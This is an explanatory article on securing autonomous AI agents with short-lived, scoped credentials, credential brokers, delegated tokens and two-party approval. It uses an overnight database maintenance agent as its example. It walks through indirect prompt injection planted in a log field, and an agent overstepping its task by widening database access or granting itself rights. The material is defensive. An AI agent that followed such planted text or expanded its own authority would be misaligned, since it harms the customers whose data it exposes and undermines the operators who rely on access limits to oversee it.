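# Short-lived credentials and two-party approval for autonomous AI agents

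## What short-lived credentials and two-party approval are for

An autonomous AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no human direction at each step. To act on other systems, the agent needs credentials, which are data that a system accepts as proof of who is calling or what the caller may do. Anyone who steals a credential, or misdirects the agent that holds it, can act with the agent's authority.

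An organization can limit the damage with two controls. It can give the agent short-lived credentials, which stop working minutes or hours after they are issued. It can also require two-party approval (also called dual approval or dual authorization), which means a change takes effect only after two separate authorized parties have agreed to it. With agents, two-party approval matters most for privilege changes, which are any changes that widen what an agent can do, including changes to the rules, credentials or people that limit it.

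### A maintenance agent with a permanent key

Suppose a company runs an online ordering service and uses an agent to keep it running overnight. The agent reads the service's logs and restarts the service when they show it failing. One night, restarting doesn't help. The logs show that the production database, the live one that holds customers' orders, is rejecting the service's queries. So the agent asks for permission to change the database's access policy, the rules for who can read or change which data.

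The quickest way to give an agent access is to hand it an administrator key on the first day. An engineer creates the key, pastes it into the agent's configuration and never has to think about permissions again. The agent's reads, restarts and policy changes all go through without any request reaching a human.

The same key can also delete the database, create new administrator accounts or switch off the logging, even when nothing is broken and the agent has no work. If a copy of the key ends up in a crash report or a code repository, it works as well as the original until somebody notices and cancels the key by hand. If several copies of the agent share the key, cancelling it stops all of them, which gives engineers a reason to delay.

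The key works as a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines this as a token that any party holding it can use, without proving that it also holds a cryptographic key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, reports that when an agent has a permanent key, the system that receives the key cannot distinguish the intended agent's calls from those sent by a compromised machine or induced by an attacker.

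A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it covers, and its lifetime is the time from issue to expiry. The administrator key has the widest possible scope and never expires, so it gives the agent standing privilege, meaning access that remains available when no task needs it. Surapani and colleagues argue that standing privilege suits agents badly, because an agent does not know in advance which tool or object a task will require. Whoever grants the access beforehand has to guess, and granting too much is less likely to interrupt the service than granting too little.

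Short-lived credentials do not by themselves end standing privilege. An agent that can fetch a new fifteen-minute administrator token at any time still has permanent administrator access.

A more careful company would give the agent one credential for reading this service's logs and, when a restart is due, another for restarting only this service. Both would expire within minutes. The agent would have no credential for changing the database's access policy until two people had approved it. How much these credentials help depends on what goes wrong.

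### Four things that can go wrong

Short-lived credentials are meant to limit the damage from theft, in which someone copies a credential and uses it elsewhere. A thief can use a token with ten minutes left for only ten minutes, but can use a permanent key for as long as the theft goes unnoticed. Expiry applies even if nobody detects the theft, which is a major advantage over revocation. Revoking a credential means ending its validity before it expires, and this usually happens only after someone notices a problem.

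Even here, expiry has two weaknesses. A thief who still has access to the agent's machine can copy the next token too. The thief can also use the ten minutes to gain lasting access. If the stolen token allows changes to the database's access policy, the thief can add an account of their own that still works after the token expires. Two-party approval blocks this second attack, because a new entry in the policy needs two approvals and the thief has stolen neither.

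In **prompt injection**, an attacker places instructions in text that an AI model reads, and the model follows them as though they came from someone authorized to give them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker controls part of the user's input to the agent, while in indirect injection, the attacker plants the instructions in a web page, document or other outside material for the agent to retrieve.

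The maintenance agent is open to the indirect form of attack through its logs, because services log what strangers send them. A customer could write in the delivery-address field that the database must admit a certain account before the next restart. If the service fails on that order, it writes the sentence to the error log, and the agent reads it. The attacker needs no access to the agent. Kim and colleagues describe this as the most constrained position for an attacker and also a highly realistic one.

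Expiry does little against prompt injection, because the credential is genuine, current and held by the right party. Surapani and colleagues class the attack as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary with real authority uses it for someone who has none. In tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), staff could frequently get an agent to follow injected instructions. One instruction was to send a personalized email, with a link that an attacker could control, to everyone the user had a meeting with. The tests show that the attack can work, but they are early and models have changed since, so they don't provide a success rate for current systems.

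Two-party approval helps with part of the problem. If the agent follows the planted sentence and requests the policy change, two people must review the request, and they can ask why a delivery address contains instructions about the database. But if the sentence tells the agent to restart the service every two minutes, the agent needs no approval because it already has permission to restart it, and customers get an outage.

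**Overstepping.** The agent exceeds its task without any attacker being involved. It tries to open the orders table to every account because it has worked out that this is the fastest way to clear the errors. CAISI's request for information on agent security, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), covers models that pursue misaligned objectives. It lists specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal in a way that the people who set it did not intend. MeriTalk, a trade publication, quotes the request on the threat that "uncompromised models" may still pose to the confidentiality, availability or integrity of systems.

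A database can't distinguish overstepping from prompt injection, because in both cases it receives a valid credential with the wrong call. The two controls therefore help about equally against both. Expiry ends the access eventually, unless the agent can renew it, and two-party approval stops the agent from widening its own rights. The distinction still matters for the defenses around those controls. Filtering hostile text out of the logs, for example, would defend against injection but not against an agent that oversteps unprompted. Surapani and colleagues sensibly assume that models are unreliable rather than malicious, and conclude that a model's output should be one input to an authorization decision and never the decision itself.

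**Operator error or malice.** A person with authority over the agent may give it the wrong permissions by mistake, or may deliberately give it excessive ones and use it to do what they could not safely do under their own name. Two-party approval fits this threat best, because a second reader will catch some of the mistakes and a malicious insider will need an accomplice. Expiry helps less, because it only limits how long a bad grant lasts, but it does end mistaken grants that everyone has forgotten.

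So in all four cases, two-party approval limits the growth of an agent's authority but does not prevent misuse of the authority the agent already has. Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. One of the threats that Surapani and colleagues list is data theft by combination, in which an agent with permission to read something also has a tool that sends messages. For example, a maintenance agent that can read logs and post to a chat channel could leak customers' addresses without gaining any new permissions.

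The gap also applies to authority that two people have just granted. After they approve the agent's request to change the access policy, a planted instruction that the agent reads five minutes later can steer how it uses that right. The obvious remedy is to make the approved right expire too, for example after twenty minutes or after the one change it was for. The main reason to use the controls together is that two people must approve any added authority, which then expires without anyone having to remember to revoke it.

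### Where the two controls come from

Neither control began with AI. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One was least privilege, the principle that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The CAISI request in the Federal Register lists least privilege among the measures organizations already apply to agents.

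"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes separation of privilege among its design principles and credits the observation to R. Needham in 1973. Where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different programs, organizations or individuals can hold the keys. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to gain access. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. For AI agents, the accident could come from a careless operator and the breach of trust from a malicious one, while deception is a fair description of prompt injection.

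Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why controls must cover the power to change permissions as well as the permissions themselves. To determine whether a user named O'Hara could get at file X, one must check whether O'Hara has access to the file, whether O'Hara may change the file's access rules, whether O'Hara may change who may change those rules, and so on up. Similarly, if the maintenance agent cannot read the orders table but can edit the access policy, it can grant itself access and then read the table. This is why the definition of a privilege change is broad, though deciding which changes deserve two approvals in practice is harder.

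The same paper briefly mentions that a password may carry an expiration date or a usage count, to limit how long a compromised one stays useful. *Kerberos* (Steiner, Neuman and Schiller, 1988) describes a working system built around this idea in the 1980s. It handled logins for Project Athena, the campus computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which by 1988 had 5,000 users and 650 workstations. A user typed a password once and received a ticket that lasted eight hours. The user's software exchanged that ticket for others, each valid for one named server and reusable until it expired.

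Software using a Kerberos ticket also had to send a fresh message encrypted under a secret session key to prove that the ticket was its own, so the ticket was not a pure bearer token. The closest modern equivalent is the sender-constrained token, which works only with a private key held by the party that received the token. A thief who took both a Kerberos ticket and its session key, for example from a public workstation where someone had forgotten to log out, could use them until the ticket expired. Steiner and colleagues call the choice of lifetime a tradeoff between security and convenience, because a shorter lifetime gives a thief less time but makes users retype their passwords more often.

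They also made an exception for the service that added users and changed passwords. The eight-hour ticket was not enough to use it, and users had to enter their password again. Otherwise, a passerby at an unattended workstation could lock out its owner or, worse, use an administrator's session to change any password in the system. The system therefore already had a stricter rule for changing access than for using it, though one person could satisfy that rule alone.

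The two-person version appears in NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, as control AC-3(2), dual authorization. The control requires two authorized people to approve a privileged command or other action chosen by the organization before it can run. NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion, and tells organizations to weigh the risk of delay when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response.

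The control's stated purpose is to reduce the risk from insiders, which is only half of one of the four cases. Extending it to deceived or overreaching programs is reasonable, since the older two-key argument explicitly covers deception, but the catalogue offers no evidence of how well the control works against such programs.

### What agents change

A conventional program with its own account, such as a nightly backup script, runs the same code against the same resources each time. An administrator can read the script, list the calls it makes and write a scope to match, but cannot list an agent's calls in advance. Kim and colleagues write that the workflow of traditional software is largely fixed in advance, while an agent can choose its workflow and actions to fit the task and the input. Some of that input is untrusted text, so a stranger can influence which calls the agent makes.

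Eight hours is a working day for a person at a keyboard, but an agent that makes one call a second makes 28,800 calls in that time. A thief's software can be just as fast, so a credential lifetime that once limited the damage tolerably well may now barely limit it. However, Kerberos tickets had long lifetimes because people found retyping a password annoying. Software can renew a credential every few minutes without annoying anybody, which removes the oldest argument for long lifetimes, though technical ones remain.

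Agents also run in many copies. If there are twenty copies of the maintenance agent, an attacker can steal a credential from any of them, and if they all read the same log, one sentence planted there reaches all twenty. Agents may also take each other's output as input, and *Agent Security RFI*, a response to the CAISI request, warns that a compromised agent can pass hostile text to another or leave it in memory that they share. Separate short-lived credentials for each copy at least let an operator cut off one without stopping the rest. Approval has no comparable fix, because twenty copies can file twenty requests for database access in the same second, and the same two people have to read them all.

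## Identifying the agent and limiting what it may request

Without an administrator key, the maintenance agent must request a credential each time it needs to read a log or restart the service. The issuer must verify the agent's identity first, but programs usually prove their identity with a credential, so the agent needs one credential to get another. An engineer could put a password in the agent's configuration, but then anyone who copied the password could request every short-lived credential that the agent can.

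Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox. Their solution separates the agent's identity from its authority to act, which the administrator key combined. The agent starts with an identity that only proves which program is running. It receives authority later, for a particular call, after a check of the user, the policy and the call itself.

Suppose the agent asks to restart the ordering service. The issuing service checks whether the agent's authority traces back to someone entitled to grant it, whether restarts are within its scope, and whether it has named the right service. Timing matters too, because a thirtieth restart in one night is more suspicious than the first. Surapani and colleagues also want evidence of what led to the request, including any outside text the agent had read. Existing tokens can carry structured facts like these, but no widely adopted vocabulary exists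 for stating the purpose a human approved. A server can therefore confirm that a token covers restarts, but not that this restart serves the approved purpose.

Even with this separation, a thief can still do harm with the starting identity. They can't read a log with it, but they can request anything the policy grants without human approval, including restarts. The starting identity therefore also has to be hard to steal and quick to expire.

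### Where the first identity comes from

A running program receives a workload identity based on evidence of where and how it runs, rather than on a stored password. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for workload identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it.

The SPIFFE standard forbids the endpoint that issues identities from requiring callers to log in, because a program that has just started has no secret to log in with. Instead, the endpoint should serve only its own machine and identify each caller through the operating system, without the caller's help.

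SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* follows the process on a machine rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). A central server issues the identities, and a small helper program runs on each machine. (Confusingly, SPIRE's name for the helper is "agent", though it involves no AI.) For the maintenance agent, the steps would be these:

1. An engineer registers the maintenance agent with the server. The entry pairs the agent's name with properties that its process must have, such as a particular Unix user account or file path.
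2. The helper starts and has to prove which machine it is on. It obtains an identity document that AWS supplies to that machine, and sends the document to the server.
3. The server checks the document with AWS, looks up further facts such as the machine's tags, and issues the helper an identity of its own.
4. The server sends the helper only the registration entries that apply to that machine. The helper requests a certificate for each entry, and the server signs it.
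5. The maintenance agent starts and asks the helper for an identity. It presents no password.
6. The helper learns from the operating system which process is calling, looks up that process's properties and compares them with the entries. If they match, it gives the agent the certificate.

Steps 2 and 3 are node attestation, which identifies the machine, and step 6 is workload attestation, which identifies the program. Here the trust starts with AWS. On a company's own hardware, it can start with a private key in a security chip or with a join token, a secret that the server generates and the helper can use only once.

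How reliably attestation identifies an agent depends on the properties listed in the entry. If the entry lists only a Unix user account, every program running under that account can obtain the agent's identity, including a script that the agent was tricked into downloading. Even with a precise entry, attestation can't detect prompt injection, because a misled agent is still the same program on the same machine.

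Twenty identical copies of the maintenance agent would all match one entry and receive one name, so an operator could not tell from that name which copy had misbehaved. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, instead proposes a separate identity for each agent session, with a name that includes both the user and the session. The identity lasts an hour by default, and the agent must go through attestation again to renew it.

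### Setting a ceiling on requests

A SPIRE entry establishes who the agent is. The company must also decide what the agent may ever request, which Surapani and colleagues would keep in a fuller record. This record names the agent's owner and purpose, the tools it may use, the sources it reads from, whether it may create other agents, and which actions need human approval. The maintenance agent's permitted requests would be to read one service's logs, restart that service, and propose a change to one database's access policy.

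This ceiling can rise without anyone deciding to raise it. If an engineer connects the maintenance agent to a chat channel, or the supplier of an existing tool adds a "delete" function, the agent can do more even though its code hasn't changed. Surapani and colleagues would require a fresh approval or a narrower scope after such changes. This seems right, because adding a tool changes the agent's privileges even when the engineer thinks of it as a convenience.

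The record applies only to registered agents. Surapani and colleagues call unregistered agents that people run on their own keys "shadow agents". They warn that heavy paperwork leads to more shadow agents, so registering an agent has to be easier than pasting in a key.

### Whose authority the agent uses

So far the agent has been acting for the company. Now suppose an engineer named Ruth, who may change the access policies of both the orders and payroll databases, asks it to propose a change to the orders database's policy. The agent could use her login, use only its own identity, or use its own identity with hers attached.

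| Choice | What the agent can reach | Who appears in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows Ruth's login | Everything Ruth can, including payroll | Ruth |
| Uses only its own identity | Its own three permissions, whoever asks | The maintenance agent |
| Uses its own identity and carries Ruth's | Only what both of them may do | The maintenance agent, acting for Ruth |

Borrowing the operator's permissions is the easiest of the three to set up and the worst. An agent at AWS ran this way. If Ruth's agent misreads its task and changes the payroll policy, the log records the change as hers, and she has no way to show otherwise.

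An agent with only its own identity can't access payroll, but it will do the same things for anybody who can send it a message. A temporary customer support worker who isn't allowed to restart anything could ask the agent for a restart and get one. The log would record the agent but not the person who asked.

Carrying both identities closes both gaps. The agent's own permissions don't cover payroll, so it can't change the payroll policy, and the support worker's don't cover restarts, so it can't restart the service for the worker. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says that an agent doing a job for the business should run under its own identity alone, and an agent doing a task for one person should carry that person's identity too. The maintenance agent would therefore run under its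 own identity at 2:10 a.m., when nobody has asked it for anything, and add a person's identity when doing a task for them. This rule is one practitioner's opinion, but the reasoning holds up in the example.

Thakker also separates the permission to propose an infrastructure change from the permission to apply it. This matters here because Ruth is allowed to apply policy changes herself. If the company also gave the agent that permission, the overlap between her permissions and the agent's would include it, and carrying both identities would not stop the agent from applying policy changes.

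The combined log entry can misattribute an action. If the agent follows a planted instruction that it reads while working on Ruth's task, its next call still goes out under both names, and the log attributes to Ruth's request something she never asked for. The two names show whose authority the agent used, but not what Ruth or the agent intended.

### Carrying two names in one token

OAuth is the usual standard for giving one program limited access to another on a user's behalf. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, adds a way to trade one token for another that is better suited to the next call. The agent's side sends the token service a subject token, which represents Ruth, and an actor token, which represents the agent. It also states where it wants to use the new token and for what. The service validates both tokens and, if its policy allows, returns a new one. The readable part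 might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-token-service",
  "sub": "ruth",
  "act": { "sub": "maintenance-agent" },
  "aud": "orders-database",
  "scope": "policy:propose",
  "exp": 1791382800
}
```

The "sub" field identifies Ruth, whose rights are in use, and "act", short for actor, identifies the agent using them. The remaining fields give the issuer, the system the token is for, the permitted action and the expiry time. The expiry time is written in seconds since the start of 1970 and here corresponds to 14:20 UTC on 7 October 2026.

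Jones calls this arrangement delegation and contrasts it with impersonation, where the new token names only Ruth and the database cannot distinguish the agent from her. Token Exchange allows both, and which one is issued depends on the token service. A company that wants the agent's name in its logs therefore has to configure the service for delegation.

The "act" field only identifies the agent and doesn't list its permissions, so the token format alone cannot limit the agent to what both parties may do. Either the token service must compare the two parties' permissions before issuing the token, or the database must compare them when it receives the token.

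The exchange does not cancel Ruth's original token. An agent that keeps a copy still has her login, so a component outside the model should carry out the exchange and withhold the original. The standard also does not tie the new token's validity to the original's. If the company revokes Ruth's token at 14:12, the agent's token may keep working until 14:20 unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on.

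A request that names several actions and several systems is broader than it looks, because it covers every action on every system. If the agent asks for "read" and "change" on both the log store and the orders database, it is asking for four rights, including the right to change the orders database.

### Sub-agents

The maintenance agent may hand part of its work to another agent, such as one that only searches logs. Surapani and colleagues describe how such handovers can obscure whose authority is being used. The main agent summarizes the task, and the sub-agent receives a partial description, then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the program but not the person who asked. To prevent this, each handover should preserve the chain of names and narrow the authority. The log searcher should be allowed to read one service's logs for a few minutes, but not to restart anything.

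Token Exchange only partly supports this. A token can nest one actor inside another, listing the log searcher, then the maintenance agent, then Ruth. But according to a May 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes internet standards, the earlier actors are informational only, and a database is not meant to base its decision on them. A later version of the draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), proposes six formats for preserving and checking the whole chain. They differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether they add cryptographic proof of it. In a separate draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token.

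Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, instead have the user sign a token that states the limits of the task. Each agent can then pass on a narrower token linked to its own. In their example, a person gives a travel agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris, and Atlas lets a flight-booking agent hold tickets worth up to $1,500. The airline's booking system can follow the chain back to the user and refuse the request if any token in it widened the limits. If the user revokes Atlas's token, the tokens derived from it fail the same check.

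Narrowing the limits at each step does not guarantee that total spending stays within budget. Atlas uses four sub-agents, for flights, hotels, restaurants and local transport. If it gave each one $1,500, every token would be narrower than its parent and would pass, but together the four could commit $6,000 against a $5,000 budget. Preventing this requires a running total across all four sub-agents, which a booking system cannot keep if it has access only to its own chain.

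Information is harder to limit than money, because amounts of money can be added up. Suppose the maintenance agent sends one sub-agent to read failed deliveries in the logs and another to read errors from the delivery calendar. The first returns customers' addresses, and the second returns the dates on which those customers have paused their deliveries because they are away. Together, these results give the maintenance agent a list of empty houses, which nobody would have approved if it had requested the list directly.

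Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem in databases, where someone can work out a protected fact from several queries that each look safe. They list limiting such combinations among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. Possible remedies include labels that follow data from tool to tool, caps on the number of queries, and human approval for sensitive conclusions. The database techniques do not carry over directly, because an agent combines material from many changing sources in ordinary language. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, make the same point about actions, whose combined effect may be something that no single authorization decision covered. Hartman recommends monitoring for access by several agents that looks harmless when each agent is checked separately. That is sensible, but it detects the combination after the company has issued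 the credentials.

### Hardware-bound keys and signed mandates

Much of the software that agents connect to is far from this stage. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Of these servers, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth.

Ganesan proposes replacing such keys with something like a passkey. A passkey is a private key that a person's phone or computer holds, often in secure hardware, and uses to log in to one website. The browser determines which site the person is on, so even a convincing fake site can't obtain a usable login. But passkeys need a human gesture, such as a fingerprint, at every login, so an agent working overnight can't use them.

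In the proposed design, a separate program called the authenticator keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. The model never has access to a key. It also cannot choose which address a login is valid for, because the software that launched the agent reads the address from the live connection. If a planted instruction sends the maintenance agent to an imitation of the orders database, the login fails because the authenticator has no key for that address.

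A human sets the limits by signing a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate specifies which services the agent may use, which actions it may take, which actions need fresh approval, whether it may delegate, and when the mandate expires. Ruth could sign one that allows log reading and restarts until Friday and requires fresh approval for any policy change. When the agent requests such a change, the authenticator sends a summary to Ruth's phone, and her signature covers only that action. If the agent may delegate, a sub-agent's mandate must stay within its parent's services, actions and expiry date. The orders database checks the signatures and the mandate before it issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

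Nobody has tested whether this design works, and Ganesan has not built a full version or reported any measurements. Ganesan judges from reading incident reports that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents and contained the other two. The design also has a weakness on ordinary computers. Secure hardware stops a malicious program from copying a key, but the program can still send the authenticator a signing request. The authenticator refuses requests from processes it did not launch, but this depends on a software check that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat.

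The related proposals are at a similar stage. Subramanian and Sengupta give a detailed design and a worked example but no measurements. Ganesan also describes several IETF drafts, including one that ties an agent's identity to a hardware-backed check of its model and policy. Another allows a key to be used only while a verified person is present at the machine, which would rule out unattended night work. Hartman's draft was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Companies can already use SPIRE, which its developers describe as ready for production, and Token Exchange, a published standard since 2020.

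Even a working Agent Authenticator would not provide two-party approval. Signing the mandate and approving each exceptional action require only one person, so Ruth could do both with her passkey alone.

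## Issuing short-lived credentials

The maintenance agent can now prove which program it is, and the company has recorded what the agent may request. The agent still needs a credential that the log store or database will accept. A credential broker is a service that checks the agent's request and then either issues a short-lived credential or makes the call on the agent's behalf.

Hartman's Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A) is a detailed design for such a service. It is an individual Internet-Draft, meaning one person submitted it to the IETF, and it is not a standard. No revised version had appeared by late August, so it lapsed on 30 September 2026 unless Hartman renewed it first. Sweeney (2026) proposed a related protocol in July, in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, but it is not a successor to CB4A. Hartman reports no measurements from a working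 broker, but his draft is useful because it spells out every step, which also lets readers see where the steps don't fit together.

### One request from start to finish

At 2:10 a.m. the ordering service starts failing, and the agent needs to read the error log. The main parts of Hartman's broker are a decision service, which approves or refuses requests, and a delivery service, which fetches secrets from a vault and hands out tokens.

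The agent fills in a form, which Hartman calls a Task Request Envelope, and signs it using its workload identity. The main fields might look like this:

```json
{
  "agent_svid": "spiffe://company.example/agent/on-call/session-0210",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-07T02:10:00Z",
  "target": {
    "service": "log-store",
    "action": "read",
    "resource": "orders-service-logs",
    "scope": ["logs:read"]
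  },
  "justification": {
    "task_id": "overnight-maintenance",
    "description": "Find out why the ordering service is failing"
  },
  "ttl_seconds": 60,
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The decision service checks the agent's identity and compares the requested service, action and scope with the company's rules and the agent's past requests. It can approve the request, refuse it, narrow it or send it to a human. Reading this log is routine, so the decision service approves the request automatically.

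An attacker may have influenced the values in the form, because the agent could have copied a resource name from a log. If the decision service pasted these values into its rules as text, a crafted name could change a rule, much as a crafted entry in a web form can change a database query. Hartman therefore requires typed fields and rules compiled in advance.

The decision service signs an approval that states the token's exact scope and lifetime, and sends it to the delivery service. The delivery service takes the company's long-lived credential from the vault, uses it to obtain a short-lived token, and wipes the long-lived credential from memory. The agent receives the token and reads the log. After sixty seconds the token stops working, and the agent cannot renew it. If the agent then decides to restart the service, it has to prove its identity again and file a new request.

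Each stage adds an audit log entry with the agent's session, the scope, the lifetime, the decision and the approver. Neither part of the broker can change or delete earlier entries, and if the log is unavailable, the broker issues nothing. Hartman's sample entry contains only a cryptographic hash of the request. Investigators can use the hash to confirm that a stored request is the original, but they can't reconstruct the request from it, so the company has to keep the signed requests as well.

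### Why the agent's reasons don't count

The decision service is exposed to hostile input because it reads forms that a hijacked agent may have written. Hartman gives it no access to secrets, so an attacker who takes it over can't copy the database password from it. The delivery service has access to secrets, but it acts only on signed approvals and makes no policy decisions. This design applies Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key principle to two programs, though the same administrators may well run both.

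Hartman forbids the decision service to evaluate the "description" field and keeps it only for investigations after an incident. The model writes the description, and planted text can control the model. A customer who can trick the agent into asking for database access can also trick it into giving a plausible reason.

Under this rule, the broker can't distinguish a request to read the log for diagnosing a failure from one for collecting customers' addresses, because the two forms differ only in the sentence that the broker ignores. To tell them apart, it would need evidence from outside the model, such as a separate record of what the agent had read before it asked.

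Some risk remains even if implementers follow the rule, contrary to Hartman's claim, because the same design shows the agent's reason to a human whenever a request needs human approval. A tired engineer may find the reason persuasive even though the software never uses it.

### Three ways to supply the credential

In the exchange above, the broker minted a token, meaning it used a long-lived credential to create a short-lived one. Hartman also describes a proxy, which makes the call itself, and a handover, in which the agent receives the long-lived key and the broker schedules that key's revocation.

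| | Proxy | Minting | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | No credential for the target service | A real credential, for seconds or minutes | The real key, until revocation |
| Added delay | An extra network hop on every call | One request per token | None |
| Compatibility | Any service, if the proxy understands its request format | Only services that can issue short-lived tokens | Any service |
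| Typical failure | An outage of the proxy stops every call | A thief can use the token until it expires | If revocation fails, the key keeps working |

Hartman advises against handover except for old services that offer nothing better.

Minting avoids a single point of failure only while the current token lasts, although Hartman's comparison lists it as having none. If the broker goes down at 2:10, an agent with a sixty-second token has no access by 2:11. The broker also refuses new requests whenever the decision service, the delivery service, the vault or the audit log is unavailable. Refusing is the safe choice for credentials, but a broken broker can also leave the ordering service down, because the agent can't get permission to restart it.

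### Minting on AWS, Google Cloud and GitHub

Hartman recommends minting as the default, partly because the large cloud platforms already do it at scale. On AWS, a broker can request temporary credentials for a role, which is a named set of permissions. An administrator writes one policy that lists who may assume the role and another that lists what the role permits. The broker makes the call described in AWS's *AssumeRole* documentation, and AWS returns an access key ID, a secret key and a session token, which the agent uses together.

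The broker can narrow the role for a single session. Suppose the company keeps its logs in an AWS storage bucket, and the role can list, read, write and delete the files there. The agent only needs to list and read them, so the broker sends this session policy with its request:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::orders-service-logs"
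    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::orders-service-logs/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The session gets only the permissions that appear in both the role and the session policy. The agent can therefore read the logs but cannot overwrite or delete them. If the broker mistakenly added a database permission to the session policy, the agent would not receive it, because the role doesn't include it.

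The session policy is optional, however, and if a broker leaves it out, the agent gets every permission in the role. This causes no error, so the omission may go unnoticed. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* describes a safeguard for the few resources that support it, including storage buckets. The company can attach a policy to the bucket that denies deletion to everyone, and an explicit denial overrides any permission granted elsewhere.

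The broker also gives each session a name, which appears in AWS's activity log. If that name identifies the agent's session, an investigator can match AWS's record of a call with the broker's record of the request.

AWS sessions last an hour by default and can't be shorter than 15 minutes. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, an undated article for the security training organization SANS Institute, describes a broker that issues an AWS session token valid for 60 seconds. AssumeRole, the AWS operation that issues such tokens, would reject that request. The agent would have to hold a token valid for at least 15 minutes, or the broker would have to make the agent's AWS calls itself.

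On Google Cloud, according to Hartman's draft, the broker impersonates a service account, an account for a program instead of a person. It calls generateAccessToken, which creates a short-lived OAuth token with that account's access.

On GitHub, the company registers an app and installs it on its code repositories. The broker authenticates as the app and requests an installation token, which expires after one hour. According to GitHub's documentation, the broker can limit the token to named repositories and permissions. As on AWS, the token can't grant more access than the app already has, and if the broker sets no limits, the agent gets all of the app's access.

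Suppose the company keeps the database's access policy in a repository. The agent proposes a change by opening a pull request, which is a suggested edit that others can review and merge into the official version. This requires write access to the repository's contents and pull requests, but GitHub's descriptions of both permissions include merging. So a token limited to that repository could still let the agent merge its own proposal. Hartman acknowledges that a minted token can only be as narrow as the target service allows. The company has to block the merge with a separate rule on the repository.

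### Tying a token to a private key

A bearer token from any of these platforms works for whoever copies it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify a way to make OAuth tokens sender-constrained. For the maintenance agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent's software creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it can share.
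2. It requests a token and attaches a proof, which is a short message that contains the public key and carries a signature made with the private key.
3. The issuer checks the signature and ties the token to the public key, for example by putting a hash of the key in the token.
4. For each call, the agent's software signs a new proof. This contains the type of call, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
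5. The log store checks the signature, confirms that the proof is recent and matches both the call and the token, and confirms that the key in the proof is the one tied to the token. If any check fails, it refuses the call.

A thief who has only the token can't complete step 4. If the thief also captures a proof, they can repeat the same type of call to the same address, but only for the seconds or minutes in which the log store accepts that proof. The log store can prevent this by recording the identifiers it has received and rejecting repeats. That may be impractical when several servers handle the same address without sharing their records.

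The proof doesn't cover the body of the request. If the agent sends a policy change to the orders database, the proof covers the address but not the text of the change. Encryption normally protects that text in transit, but a compromised proxy that decrypts the traffic could alter it without invalidating the proof.

DPoP also can't stop a hijacked agent from signing. If the agent follows a planted instruction, its software signs the resulting call like any other. Nor can DPoP stop an attacker who runs code inside the agent's process from signing. Fett and colleagues note that such an attacker can keep creating proofs while the client is online, even if secure hardware prevents them from copying the key.

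The attacker can also sign proofs with future dates and use them later from another machine. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value it recently supplied. Where servers don't do this, Fett and colleagues recommend short lifetimes even for tokens tied to a key, because a proof made in advance works only with the token it names.

In Hartman's draft, the agent generates its own key pair. Hartman concedes that an attacker who steals both the token and the private key defeats the protection, and an attacker who can read the agent's memory may well find both. Ganesan's separate authenticator would be a safer place for the key.

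A more ordinary obstacle is that the receiving service has to check the proof. A service that doesn't support DPoP will most likely ignore the key information and accept the token as a bearer token. The agent gets no error, and the company may believe its tokens are protected when they aren't. Posta (2026) writes in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* that GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys and the overwhelming majority of OAuth tokens for online business software have no such check.

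### Giving the agent no credential at all

Posta concludes that most companies should use a proxy by default and mint tokens only as an exception, the reverse of Hartman's recommendation. This opinion is not neutral, because Posta's post promotes agentgateway, a proxy with a commercial edition.

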